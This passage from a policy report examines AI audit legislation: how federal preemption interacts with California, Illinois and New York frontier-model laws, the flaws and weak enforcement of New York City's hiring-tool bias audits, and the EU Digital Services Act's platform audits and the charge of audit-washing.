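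A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the bill's limits on state law. The bill would therefore probably override the Illinois audit requirement. California's register of auditors might remain in force, because the bill blocks duties on developers and the register mainly imposes duties on auditors. The limits would apply from enactment, but the federal annual audits would start a year later, and the licensed auditors might start work later still. If licensing were delayed, the largest developers could have a compliance audit but nobody to judge whether their frameworks were adequate.

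Republicans have also disagreed over limits on state law. Representative Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the earlier draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, in the California Assembly on 7 December. Her office's summary, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), presents it as a response to the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. It was unclear whether any of them met the reporting threshold under California's existing law. The bill would require developers to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. According to Newsweek, these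 orders could suspend a model's training, use or release.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on AB 1, notes that the bill would lower the threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure. He strongly supports the bill but expects fixes to some technical problems. The state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor, which improves its chances of passing. But if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as written, most of AB 1's duties on audits and incident reports would probably be unenforceable.

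## What mandatory audits have produced so far

Two laws that require companies to have their algorithmic systems audited have been in force long enough to produce public records. New York City has enforced its audit rule for hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. New York's rules set an exact formula, while the EU relied on general duties, so the records also show how precise rules and open standards work in practice.

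### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

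A covered tool is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produces a simplified output such as a score or a recommendation. The output must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's final rule, an output meets this test only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

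If an employer gives a tool's score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, an interview 35 per cent and a written test 25 per cent, the law covers the tool. If the employer then raises the interview to 40 per cent and cuts the test to 20, the tool falls outside the law, because its score no longer has more weight than every other factor.

An independent auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule sets no qualifications for auditors and does not stop them from taking a job with the employer once the audit ends.

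### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

The main calculation in a bias audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30 and 20 per cent, and the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. The auditor repeats this calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

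If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They work for Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.02 / 0.18 = 0.11.

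The ratio also does not measure whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that chose people at random would score close to 1.0. The required audit does not cover age or disability. For small groups, a single outcome can noticeably change the ratio. In one of the city's own examples, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79, and advancing one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data.

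Although the formula is exact, the rules do not specify whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, how they get access, or how they should interpret the evidence, as Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

### Why so few employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes searching for each employer's documents. The students and researchers found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published a report. Most of the employers sampled hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are less informative about shops and restaurants.

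The figures may not show mass disobedience. An employer without a report might use no tool, use one outside the law's definition, or be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Where an employer is right about that, better enforcement would not produce an audit. For example, the law does not require one from a company that gives interviews as much weight as the tool's score.

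Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work*. Interviewees complained that the definition gave employers too much discretion, and those who knew how the law was drafted blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers. Many interviewees sold audits and stood to gain from a broader law, but the employers' replies to Wright and colleagues are consistent with their complaint.

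The definition does not explain every missing report, and some are failures of enforcement. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They calculate that an employer could owe at most $547,500 a year for ignoring the law, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 might help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination claim.

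### Missing and borrowed data

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found nine such ratios out of 386, about 2.3 per cent. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios. The city's first worked example has 23, and if each ratio independently had a 2.3 per cent chance of being low, about 41 per cent of audits of that size would include at least one low ratio (1 − 0.977²³ ≈ 0.41).

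The published ratios may also be wrong, because 83 per cent of the audits were missing the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them, the rate for women would be 270 / 1,500, or 18 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.60. If all 500 were women and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be 1.71.

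On this worst-case assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

Interviewees in *Auditing Work* said that when demographic data was missing, auditors often inferred race and sex from names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because about half the national population is female. The law binds employers, but vendors often hold the data, which made it harder to obtain. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get it.

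The city also lets several employers that use the same tool pool their data, which can hide a bad result. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, and each advances 30 of the men. Nine of them advance 29 women and the tenth advances 15. The pooled rates are 30 per cent for men and 27.6 per cent for women, so all ten can publish a ratio of 0.92, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.50. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

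When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. Auditors did so in about 16 per cent of the reports, and in at least one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number function, so a ratio calculated from them gives no information about the tool.

Stricter enforcement would not fix most of these faults, because the rules allow pooling, test data and large numbers of unknown applicants. The city would have to change what evidence it accepts and, if it has the power, place duties on vendors.

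### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department responsible.

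The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

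This comparison is the clearest evidence of weak enforcement. All 32 companies had accepted that they should publish something, so neither a narrow definition nor a refusal to publish can explain why one set of officials found 17 times as many problems as the other. But these problems were only potential violations, and the department did not agree to investigate them all.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including those for better complaint handling and more technical help. It declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. This is a serious gap because rejected candidates cannot know how much weight the employer gave to a score, so they seldom know they have anything to complain about.

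### The EU's platform audits

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms and search engines classed as very large must pay an independent organisation to audit them each year. The audit covers compliance with all their duties under the Act, including those on illegal content, recommendations, advertising and the protection of children. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, note that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels that accountants use. The opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. The report goes to the European Commission, which can use it in enforcement.

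A delegated regulation of 2024, a set of detailed rules made by the Commission, covers auditors' methods, independence and qualifications. Evidence has to be relevant, sufficient and reliable, but the regulation sets no thresholds for this. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a draft required auditors to consider three kinds of risk:

- inherent risk, that the platform would break a duty if it had no controls;
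- control risk, that its controls would miss the breach;
- detection risk, that the auditor would miss it too.

Accountants often calculate audit risk by multiplying three probabilities: that a breach occurs, that the company's own controls miss it, and that the auditor misses it too. If the first is 50 per cent and the second 40 per cent, the auditor can keep the overall risk to 5 per cent only if the third is at most 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05). Nobody has good estimates of the first two for a recommender system that changes every week.

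The first reports came out in late 2024. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four of them, covering August 2023 to June 2024. The accountancy firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its rival KPMG had audited TikTok. EY also audited Pinterest, according to the references in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). The auditors used ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, and handled the same duties in quite different ways:

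| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not tell whether the settings worked throughout the period |
| Show no advertising based on profiling to known minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", without publishing a figure | Accepted the age that users stated | Did not examine how TikTok determines age |
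| Do not target advertising with sensitive data, such as health or sexual orientation | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were contractually responsible for their data | Tested that the system blocked advertisements with banned keywords |

KPMG wrote that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommender systems. It also issued a disclaimer of opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission had open proceedings. Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms received positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that pattern lasts, auditors will learn that admitting these limits gets their clients worse results.

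The audit of Facebook and Instagram shows how much findings can depend on how age is defined. The ban on profiling applies when a platform is aware "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. Meta, which owns both services, showed no advertisements to users it identified as minors. But EY accepted users' stated ages, so a 13-year-old who had entered a false year of birth counted as an adult, and the audit could not determine how many such children there were.

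Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the reports. EY may have recorded better evidence in confidential annexes, but the public cannot rely on figures it has not seen. Auditors may also have improved in later rounds.

Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also run test accounts that imitate users, for example a teenager and an adult with the same interests, and compare the advertising each receives. They cite earlier research in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. A review of TikTok's documents would probably have missed this. However, small choices in how test accounts are run, such as how long each session lasts, can change the result.

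### The charge of audit-washing

Critics fear that weak audits make bad systems look acceptable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with companies that exaggerate how green they are. It gives the example of an outside privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly during a period when courts ruled against the company. Such assessments compared a company with its own goals instead of an outside standard.

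Good evidence from New York supports the charge. Gerchick and colleagues describe an audit based entirely on test data that marked every result green. One vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. In the EU, an audit could similarly mislead parents if it relied on users' stated ages to reach a positive conclusion about advertising to children.

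An audit can also be thorough and still change little. The German Marshall Fund discusses a civil rights audit that Facebook commissioned and published in 2020. The auditors harshly criticised the company's decisions on hate speech and elections, but Facebook was free to ignore their recommendations and said it would not make every change they called for.

Even poor audits have left records that did not exist before, which is the best reply to the critics. Because of Local Law 144, people outside the companies know that more than half of the published audits included a ratio below 0.8, and the comptroller had reports to check. KPMG's admissions are public because the DSA requires reports. One interviewee in *Auditing Work* compared New York's law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to be made before the later ones can be better.

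The laws have also encouraged the development of audit methods. For New York, Lam and colleagues designed an audit that adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the required ratios. Gerchick and colleagues published a dataset and software for analysing future audits. However, Terzis and colleagues warn that large accountancy firms could absorb this kind of work and dilute it with standard procedures and tight deadlines.

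There is much less evidence of corrections. Some interviewees said that clients had improved their documentation, and that companies initially reluctant to share data gave full access once early results suggested a problem. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, which avoids the audit but may or may not make its hiring fairer. Nobody has shown that discrimination fell, and Wright and colleagues think that researchers cannot find out under the present law because they do not know how many employers use covered tools.

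On balance, the charge of audit-washing seems fair as a criticism of many of these audits' findings about the systems. It is too harsh on the laws as a whole, because much of the evidence against the audits comes from documents that the laws forced companies to publish. Those documents are useful mainly when independent readers study them closely, and in New York the first to do so were academics and campaigners.

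### What the two regimes predict for frontier developers

New York's most visible failure is unlikely to recur when the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. The Illinois law covers developers based on computing power and revenue, so a company cannot escape it by changing how much weight it gives to a score. There are also so few large frontier developers that a missing report would be obvious. Uncooperative vendors should be less of a problem too, because the developer holds most of the evidence about its own model and must share what auditors reasonably need.

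The DSA is a closer precedent because it imposes broad duties on rich, technically complex companies that pay their own auditors. Its audits suggest that auditors will apply the same words in very different ways, and that some will adopt the company's own reading of a vague term. This is more likely in Illinois, where the developer writes most of the commitments it is audited against. Auditors will probably also struggle, as KPMG did, to reach a conclusion about a whole year in which the system kept changing.

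The comptroller's review found that the city's staff missed most of the apparent problems, even though they had complete public summaries of fairly simple calculations. Illinois officials will have only a handful of reports to read, but these will be far more technical, and developers may redact them. Without their own specialists, the officials could easily accept a weak audit.

Neither regime helps much in predicting whether audits will prevent a catastrophe. An auditor can calculate a selection rate from last year's records, and researchers can sample the billions of recommendations that platforms make. But the harms that Illinois wants to prevent are so rare that several years of clean reports could reflect either excellent safeguards or luck.
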